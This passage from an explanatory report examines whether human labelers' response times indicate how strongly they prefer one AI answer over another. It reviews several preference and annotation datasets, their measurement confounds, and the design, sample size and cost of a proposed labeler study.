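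observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of time × reliability of agreement)

Suppose that decision time accounted for a fifth of the variation in MultiPref's times, and the strength of the individual labeler's preference for half of the variation in agreement, giving reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. A true correlation of −0.25 between decision time and strength of preference would then appear as −0.25 × √(0.2 × 0.5), or about −0.08, which is what Kaufmann and colleagues found within labelers.

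These reliabilities are invented, and other values would lead to very different conclusions. In the following table, all of the reliabilities are again invented.

| Reliability of time | Reliability of agreement | True correlation that would appear as −0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | −0.65 |

The observed correlation is therefore compatible with either a strong relation between decision time and preference strength or almost none. That doesn't help a developer who wants to use MultiPref's times, because the method has to work with the noisy total. But the result can't refute the claim that decision time and preference strength are associated unless somebody measures how reliable the measurements are.

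Measuring lasting differences between labelers takes repeated judgements by the same people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses 500 sentence pairs that four people labelled and explained. The same people reassessed the labels and explanations two months later, which lets researchers separate these differences from items that are hard for everyone. MultiPref's four labels per pair can't show how consistent any one labeler is.

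Attenuation also can't account for errors that aren't random. Text length affected both time and agreement, and strong preferences may have led to longer justifications. Such errors can strengthen, weaken or reverse a correlation.

### Simpler forms, different results

If the long form hid the relation in MultiPref, it should be easier to find where people make one quick judgement at a time. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) analysed 2,100 such judgements, all yes-or-no. Three experts read each conversation between a secondary-school student and a chatbot about a maths problem, and judged whether the student had met a given criterion. Half of the judgements took 4.1 seconds or less, but the longest recorded time was over 24 hours, probably because someone had left the page open.

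Burleigh capped each expert's longest times, expressed every time relative to that expert's usual speed, and took the median of the three experts' times for each decision. The experts disagreed on 213 decisions, or 10%. These took nearly one standard deviation longer on average than unanimous decisions, and the correlation between time and disagreement was 0.32. If the times were roughly normally distributed, there would be about a 74% chance that a decision the experts disagreed on took longer than a unanimous one.

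That is about four times as strong as the correlation within labelers in MultiPref. Averaging three people's times removes some noise, but it can raise a correlation by a factor of at most √3, from 0.08 to 0.14. So most of the gap must have another cause, and the simpler task is an obvious candidate.

Burleigh also compared the times with three small language models' confidence ratings for their own scores of the same conversations. All three gave lower ratings when the experts took longer, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.43. This comparison is useful because the models' ratings don't depend on what the experts chose. However, Burleigh didn't adjust the times for the length of the conversations, and a long, rambling one could both slow the experts down and lower a model's confidence rating. The experts were also applying a rubric, so their times may show how clearly a student met it rather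 than how strongly somebody prefers one answer to another.

Even with a short form, response time doesn't always track agreement between labellers. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. They measured speed as the time between one submitted label and the next. These times were almost the same whether all three students agreed on a tweet, two agreed or none did.

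Abdulmumin and colleagues pooled the tweets from the whole project for this comparison, and both speed and agreement changed as the project went on. The median gap fell from about 20 seconds in the training round to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Changes like these can hide a relation, as this invented example shows:

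| | Tweets they agreed on | Tweets they disagreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the project | 90 tweets, 19 seconds each | 10 tweets, 22 seconds each |
| Late in the project | 60 tweets, 9 seconds each | 40 tweets, 12 seconds each |
| Whole project | 15 seconds on average | 14 seconds on average |

The contested tweets take three seconds longer to label in both periods, but they look slightly faster overall because most of them come in the later period, when everyone labels faster.

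Agreement was also a questionable measure of a tweet's clarity in this project. The three students' agreement was 0.98 when they all labelled a tweet within the same minute, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. They couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but they may sometimes have sat together and talked, in which case their agreement would partly reflect their schedules. Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that the later batches overlapped with university tests and deadlines, which spread the work over more days.

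### Timing the reading and not the form

*Tracing How Annotators Think* allows a more direct check of whether the ratings and justifications hid the relation in MultiPref. Three people compared each of the 1,000 pairs of language-model answers in its dataset, PreferRead. The text was blurred except where the labeler held the mouse, so the software could record how long they spent on each word. Labelers explained their choice only afterwards, in a separate question, so their reading time didn't include that work.

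Pairs of labelers who disagreed took an average of 338 milliseconds per word to read the two answers, compared with 315 for pairs who agreed. For answers of typical length, that is a difference of about six seconds in a minute and a half. With about 3,000 pairs, the reported test result corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05.

When researchers measured reading time alone, its relation with disagreement was no stronger than in MultiPref. This counts against the idea that the justifications masked a strong relation. It isn't conclusive, because the comparison didn't adjust for differences in reading speed between people, and that omission would have made the relation look weaker. Each person also judged only ten pairs, and several complained that the mouse slowed them down. The study used agreement as its measure, which has the problems that the necklace example shows.

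PreferRead also shows why total time is hard to interpret. Labelers who agreed were more likely to have gone back to a text they had already read, while those who disagreed were more likely to have switched back and forth between the two answers. Both add to the total time, but going back once may be a final check by someone who has decided, whereas switching suggests indecision. Of the labelers who reread anything, 74% finished on the answer they chose.

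People also skipped more words in the answer they rejected (22 on average) than in the one they chose (16), mostly towards the end. This suggests that reading time contains some information about preference, although most methods treat it as irrelevant and subtract it.

In some data, very fast and very slow answers may both be unreliable. The correlation between response time and reliability can then be close to zero even though the times contain useful information. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) reports that people took about two and a half minutes per evaluation to score language-model answers in a dataset called KUDGE. In 8% of cases, two people's scores differed by more than two points. These large disagreements often came with very short times or times over 1,000 seconds, and the researchers suspected carelessness or lost concentration.

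### When projects discard the fastest answers

Many data projects already use response times, but they assume that very fast answers are bad. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. It calculates how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time, and treats a high share of such ratings as a sign of inattention.

*RSI Arena* (2026) applied a similar rule to choices between two answers. Visitors to a website asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The organisers counted a vote only if the visitor had taken long enough to read both answers, and dropped every vote from browsers that mostly failed this check. After further filtering, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained. In a second round, 1,319 of 1,444 votes passed.

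ResponseRank would give the most weight to the kind of votes these projects throw away. A developer could remove impossibly fast answers before ranking the rest, but the right cut-off differs greatly between people.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports large differences in how long labelers took to compare two stories. The fastest labeler's median time was 108 seconds per pair, and the slowest's was 418. Reading both stories in full in 108 seconds requires reading over 550 words a minute and leaves no time to rate them on six qualities. The researchers kept the data of one very fast labeler, who had extensive training in rapid literary reading and worked at a steady pace throughout. A fixed minimum time based on an ordinary reader would have excluded this person's work.

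Differences of this size are also a problem for the method Echenique and colleagues proposed in 2026. It assumes that everyone is equally cautious, so it would tend to attribute stronger preferences to the fastest reader.

### Response times outside the laboratory

Field data from mobile advertising give a more encouraging result. In *Combining Choice and Response Time Data*, Chiong, Shum and colleagues (2024) studied how smartphone users responded to more than 230,000 showings of video advertisements for apps. They could not control who was watching or what else the person was doing.

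Chiong and colleagues adapted the drift-diffusion model to estimate how much users valued advertised apps. The estimates correlated positively with measures of engagement that the researchers had not used to fit the model. This check is valuable because it compares the estimates with what people did later, rather than with the same choices again. The researchers conclude that adding response times improves the estimates.

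An early draft, *Split-second Decision-Making in the Field* (2018), explains that the researchers needed a two-stage version of the standard model to fit the way mobile advertisements work. Someone who wanted to use a labeler's response times might similarly have to model the reading, the choice and the rest of the form separately.

The success with advertisements doesn't transfer directly to labelling, because users were deciding whether an app interested them personally, with one action and very little to read. But the study shows that noisy response times recorded outside the laboratory can contribute to useful estimates of preference, so the setting doesn't by itself explain the weak result in MultiPref.

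### Which datasets contain times

Echenique and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that standard preference datasets don't yet log response times, and urged developers to start recording them. MultiPref is an exception, though it logs only the total time. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) released recordings of the eye movements of 24 people as they evaluated answers from language models. They found that people read the answers they preferred differently from those they didn't.

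| Dataset | Task | What the researchers timed |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Choose between two answers, rate them and justify the choice | The whole form |
| Story pairs | Compare two stories on six qualities | The whole form |
| KUDGE | Score answers | The whole evaluation |
| DICES-350, one part of DICES | Rate the safety of a conversation | All the questions about one conversation |
| Maths conversations | Decide whether a student met a criterion | One yes-or-no judgement |
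| Setswana tweets | Label the sentiment | The gap between two submitted labels |
| PreferRead | Choose between two answers | The mouse's time on each word |
| OASST-ETC | Evaluate answers | Eye movements |

The maths conversations have the cleanest times but contain no preferences. MultiPref has thousands of preferences between answers, but its times include several other tasks. PreferRead and OASST-ETC show where people spent their reading time, but the labellers had to uncover the text with a mouse or sit in front of an eye tracker, which ordinary labelling projects don't require.

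## What a study with real labelers would have to do

None of these datasets combines clean decision times with preferences between ordinary AI answers, so researchers would have to collect both. They would also need labelers who care which answer is better. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) let participants pick topics they wanted to learn about from a list. A new study could also use a list, so that researchers could prepare the answers in advance. Each labeler could then receive the full answer they chose in one randomly drawn pair, much as the students in the snack experiment ate what they picked.

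Suppose 200 labelers each judge 60 pairs of answers, with about 50 words in each answer, over four short sessions a few days apart. Every session includes the same 20 pairs and ten new ones, so each labeler makes 120 judgements. In an untimed fifth session, the labelers say how much they care about the difference between the answers in each pair.

### Separating reading from deciding

The simplest way to remove reading time is to show the two answers without any buttons. The labeler presses a key after reading both, the choice buttons appear, and the clock starts.

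The objection is that people decide while they read. In *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation* (2017), Kang, Petzschner and colleagues showed five people moving dots for a period that the researchers controlled. The participants had to wait for a tone before reporting the direction, and then set a clock hand to the moment when they felt they had decided. For four of the five, this moment came earlier when the motion was stronger, and the fitted model placed their decisions before the dots disappeared. Timing their responses from the tone would therefore not have measured how long they took to decide.

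Brain recordings in *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* also suggest that people largely stop taking in evidence once they have privately committed to an answer. With text, *Tracing How Annotators Think* concludes from the words people skipped that they often reach a judgement partway through. If labelers have already decided when the buttons appear, the time after that may measure little more than a key press, so finding no relation between that time and preference strength wouldn't refute the association claim.

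Researchers could avoid this by showing the difference between the answers last. In half of the pairs, the two answers would be identical except for one sentence. Labelers would read the shared text first and press a key, and then both versions of the missing sentence would appear together with the buttons. Nobody could prefer either answer before that point. If each version has 15 words, reading both takes about 7 seconds, and someone who reads 10% faster saves only 0.7 seconds.

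These pairs are artificial, so the other half should pair ordinary answers that differ throughout. For these ordinary pairs, the software would record both when the labeler finished reading and when they chose. If stronger preferences produced faster answers only in the artificial pairs, decision time would reflect preference strength, but developers still couldn't extract it from ordinary logs.

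A few labelers could also click on the word at which they felt they had decided. Kang and colleagues have good reason to trust such reports, because a drift-diffusion model fitted only to the reported times predicted how accurately four of the five participants chose. But those participants had practised extensively with the clock, and labelers would need practice too.

Tracking where people look would provide another check. Webcams are cheap, but *Tracing How Annotators Think* describes them as too imprecise for the small eye movements of reading. Chang and colleagues used webcams, and removed 24 of their 83 workers and 9.4% of the tasks after checking the data. They also recorded mouse movements, which closely matched eye movements only when answers were long enough to need scrolling. For 50-word answers, testing a small group with a laboratory eye tracker, as Lopez-Cardona and colleagues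 did, would be better. Having people uncover blurred text with the mouse works remotely but slows them down, so it should also be limited to a subset.

### Recording a single choice

The study should stop the clock when the labeler makes a single forced choice between A and B, and collect all ratings and justifications on a later screen, unlike MultiPref. Like the toy experiment with texts, it should have no tie button. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allowed ties, and 148 of the 821 judgements that passed the quality checks were ties.

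Response time also includes the time it takes to press the key. *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions* separates the time people take to commit to an answer from the time they take to make the movement. Labelers who keep a finger on each of two keys barely have to move, unlike those who must steer a mouse to a button.

### Measuring strength without the clock

The researchers need measures of preference strength that don't depend on response time. Each available measure has flaws, so they should use several.

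Repeated judgements show how consistently a labeler prefers one answer. The repeats should come days later and in reversed order, to make them harder to recognise. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, then rated the same pairs again after a delay and in reversed order. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. The researchers should compare response times from the first session with choices from the later ones. If both came from the same session, a moment of distraction could make a choice both slow and inconsistent.

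Four judgements of the same pair can identify close pairs but can't measure strong preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler with a utility difference of 3 picks the better answer all four times in 82% of cases, and one with a difference of 5 does so in 97%. Inconsistency may also be deliberate. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment in which 71% of people gave different answers to a question repeated several times in a row, though they knew it was the same question.

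Bids measure value more directly. A labeler could name the most they would pay to receive the better answer instead of the worse one. The researchers would then draw a price at random, and if it was below the bid, the labeler would pay that price and receive the better answer. Under these rules, the best strategy is to bid one's true value, but people often misunderstand the rules. Cason and Plott, in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, used such a procedure to measure the value of a card that could be exchanged for $2. The method failed to recover the $2, and they attribute this to some participants misunderstanding the task.

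Hypothetical payments are simpler, but *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) notes that the amounts people state depend on how the question is framed. Whitfill and Slocum also suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. This would remove real differences too, because someone who cared ten times as much about every pair would get the same scores as everyone else.

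A trade-off question compares the strength of two preferences without using money. The labeler sees two pairs they have already judged and may replace the worse answer with the better one in only one pair. Their preference is stronger in the pair they pick. This method only ranks preferences by strength, and the labeler has to reread four answers.

Stated strength is the easiest measure to collect, but people may judge the strength of their preferences partly by how fast they answered. A labeler who remembers answering instantly might mark "strong" for that reason, which would make response time correlate with stated strength even if speed had nothing to do with value. Asking about strength days later, in the fifth session, reduces this risk. If response times correlated with stated strength but not with the trade-off answers, the researchers should suspect that labelers had still judged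 strength by speed.

### Changing the causes of fast answers

To rule out other causes of fast answers, such as an easy topic, the researchers should create the differences between answers themselves and assign them at random. For example, they could take a good answer about roasting a chicken and introduce one of four errors:

| | Easy to notice | Hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | "Chicken" is misspelt in the first line | The parsley is 12 g in the method but 10 g in the ingredients |
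| Serious | The answer recommends serving the chicken raw | The safe inner temperature is 47°C instead of 74°C |

Each labeler compares the good answer with one of the faulty versions. Both answers have to be shown in full, because showing only the sentence that differs would make the hidden errors obvious. If labelers are faster when the error is easy to see than when it is hidden, but no faster when it is serious than when it is minor, response times reflect how visible an error is and not how much it matters. The study also needs errors of intermediate seriousness, and should use the bids to check that labelers agree about which errors are serious.

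Adding the same 30 neutral words to both answers tests how length affects response time. At a standard reading speed, the extra 60 words should add about 14 seconds without changing the preference. If labelers skim, the increase will be smaller, and the researchers will know not to use that speed to correct for length.

The researchers can vary how cautious labelers are by changing the penalty for mistakes or setting a deadline. *Incorporation of a cost of deliberation time in perceptual decision making* describes an experiment with moving dots in which people won a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. A bar on the screen showed how fast they had been earning points over the previous two minutes. In labelling, matters of taste have no right answer, but one response is better in the pairs with serious errors. The researchers could award points on those pairs without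 telling labelers which ones they are, and raise the penalty for mistakes in some blocks. Other blocks could have a deadline.

How labelers earn their basic pay also matters. The people in *Tracing How Annotators Think* received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, so they earned more per hour if they finished sooner. In the new study, half of the labelers could work on the same terms, and the other half could earn a fixed amount for a session of fixed length. Konovalov and Krajbich likewise removed any gain from rushing in the bargaining game described earlier, by showing players the outcome of an offer only after 11 seconds, however early the buyer had decided.

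Finally, some labelers should know how their response times will be used. In the same game, buyers under observation hurried only after a changed line in the instructions drew attention to their speed, so a sentence in a consent form isn't enough. Everyone in the labeler study could first see a general notice that the site records their activity. After two sessions, the researchers would tell half of them explicitly that fast answers will count as strong preferences. The other half would show how much people speed up through practice alone. The researchers should also check whether the informed labelers hurried more on some topics than on others, since only uneven hurrying would change the ranking of each person's times.

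### A test for each claim

For the association claim, the researchers would estimate how each labeler's response times change with preference strength:

log(time) = usual speed + b × strength + c × words + d × trial number + noise

The model includes a usual speed and a slope, *b*, for each labeler. *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions* uses a model that also lets effects differ from person to person. A slope of −0.1 means that response time falls by about 10% for each extra unit of strength. The claim holds if the slope is negative for most labelers, including on the pairs where the researchers assigned the size of the error.

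To test the claim that response times add information, the study would train one reward model on the choices, text lengths and labelers' identities, and another on the same data plus response times. It would then compare how well the two models predict new choices, both by the same labelers in later sessions and by new labelers.

A third model would receive shuffled times. Kang and colleagues made a similar check and found that felt decision times predicted choices better than shuffled ones for four people, with *p* values between 0.002 and 0.045, but not for the fifth (*p* = 0.71). In the labeler study, the researchers should shuffle times only among one person's answers to texts of similar length. If they shuffled all the times together, the model with real times could predict better merely because those times reveal which labelers are slow or which texts are long.

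The study must also build its models without using the test choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its model only on people left out of training, and selects its features anew from the training group each time. Chang and colleagues report that gaze and mouse data raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, but they picked the 50 most useful features using all of their data, which can inflate the result. Their model's input also included data on how people had read the answers it was evaluating. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has read yet, so it can use response times only from its training pairs.

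The measurement claim is harder to establish. The researchers would fit a curve that converts response time to preference strength on one topic, such as recipes, and apply it unchanged to medical questions. They would then test the curve against the answers to the trade-off questions. If the curve implies that a labeler's medical preference is stronger than their recipe preference, the labeler should usually choose to replace the medical answer. The same curve should also work when the penalty for mistakes rises.

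Even real bids don't put different people on a common scale. A wealthy labeler may offer $2 for an improvement that a poorer labeler values more but would pay only 50 cents for. Sawarni and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that one reward function describes everyone. The toy experiment with assigned points is a better way to test comparisons between people.

### How many labelers the study needs

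Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. For a correlation of *r* between independent observations, the number they need is about

3 + (2.8 / atanh(r))²

where atanh(r), the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is almost equal to *r* when *r* is small. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% limit, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% chance. A correlation of 0.30, close to what Burleigh found with quick yes-or-no judgements, takes about 85 observations. A correlation of 0.08, as in MultiPref, takes about 1,220.

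Answers from one person aren't independent evidence about labelers in general. If a single labeler supplied all 1,220, the researchers would learn a lot about that labeler's habits and almost nothing about anyone else's. Suppose the true correlation averages −0.08 but varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.15, so that nearly a third of labelers are actually slower when their preferences are stronger. The study would then need about this many people:

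| Answers per labeler | Labelers needed | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89 | 1,780 |
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 400 | 31 | 12,400 |

Raising the number of answers per labeler from 100 to 400 triples the total work and reduces the number of labelers needed by only nine, so recruiting more people is more efficient. The pairs should also vary, because many judgements of a few pairs might only reveal something odd about those texts.

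Under the same assumptions, a study with 200 labelers and 60 different pairs each could detect an average correlation as small as 0.04. Comparisons between groups are less sensitive. With 100 labelers who know how their response times will be used and 100 who don't, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.08 between the groups' correlations. It might miss a change that halved the correlation.

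Small gains in prediction also take a lot of data to detect. Suppose one of two reward models is right and the other wrong on 10% of the test choices. Detecting a difference of one percentage point in accuracy then takes nearly 8,000 independent test choices. The 200 labelers would supply 12,000 first judgements. The researchers could test on all of them by repeatedly training on four-fifths of the labelers and predicting the judgements of the rest.

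At 45 seconds per judgement, the four timed sessions would take each labeler an hour and a half, and the final session might take another 50 minutes. At $14 an hour, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, wages for all 200 labelers would be about $6,500.

### Whether asking would be cheaper

Even if response times passed these tests, developers could instead spend the same money on asking about preference strength or buying more labels. The table below shows what 100 hours of labelling would yield at 45 seconds per judgement, assuming a question about strength takes two seconds. For payments, it uses the 6 to 10% extra time that Whitfill and Slocum's labelers estimated.

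| What the developer collects | Pairs labelled in 100 hours |
|---|---|
| A choice, with its response time | 8,000 |
| A choice and a stated strength | About 7,700 |
| A choice and a hypothetical payment | 7,300 to 7,500 |
| Two labelers' choices | 4,000 |
| Four labelers' choices | 2,000 |

When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by the agreement of four labelers, they matched the RewardBench 2 performance of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But 70 pairs with four labels each require 280 judgements, compared with 100 for ordinary training. Ranking by agreement therefore saves money only if the project needs the extra labels for another reason.

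Asking labelers to state how strong their preference is takes about 4% more labour, and in the same experiments the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Payments look more promising. Whitfill and Slocum found that a model trained on payments predicted unseen payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. However, that comparison favours payments, because only the model trained on them had learned their scale.

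Response times cost the least and could save a lot, though nobody has yet shown such a saving with real labelers. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, ResponseRank matched choice-only training using 61% to 83% of the data, depending on how the researchers generated the times. On a project that spends $100,000 on labels, even the smaller saving of 17% would be $17,000, more than twice the wages for the study.

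The study should therefore compare the methods at equal cost. The researchers would train one reward model on choices with response times, another on slightly fewer choices with stated strengths, and a third on half as many pairs with two labels each. They would then test how well all three predict the choices of the same new labelers. A fourth model, trained on both stated strengths and response times, would show whether response times improve predictions when stated strengths are already available. If they don't, spending two seconds asking labelers how strong their preference is would be the better choice, even if people do answer faster when their preferences are stronger.
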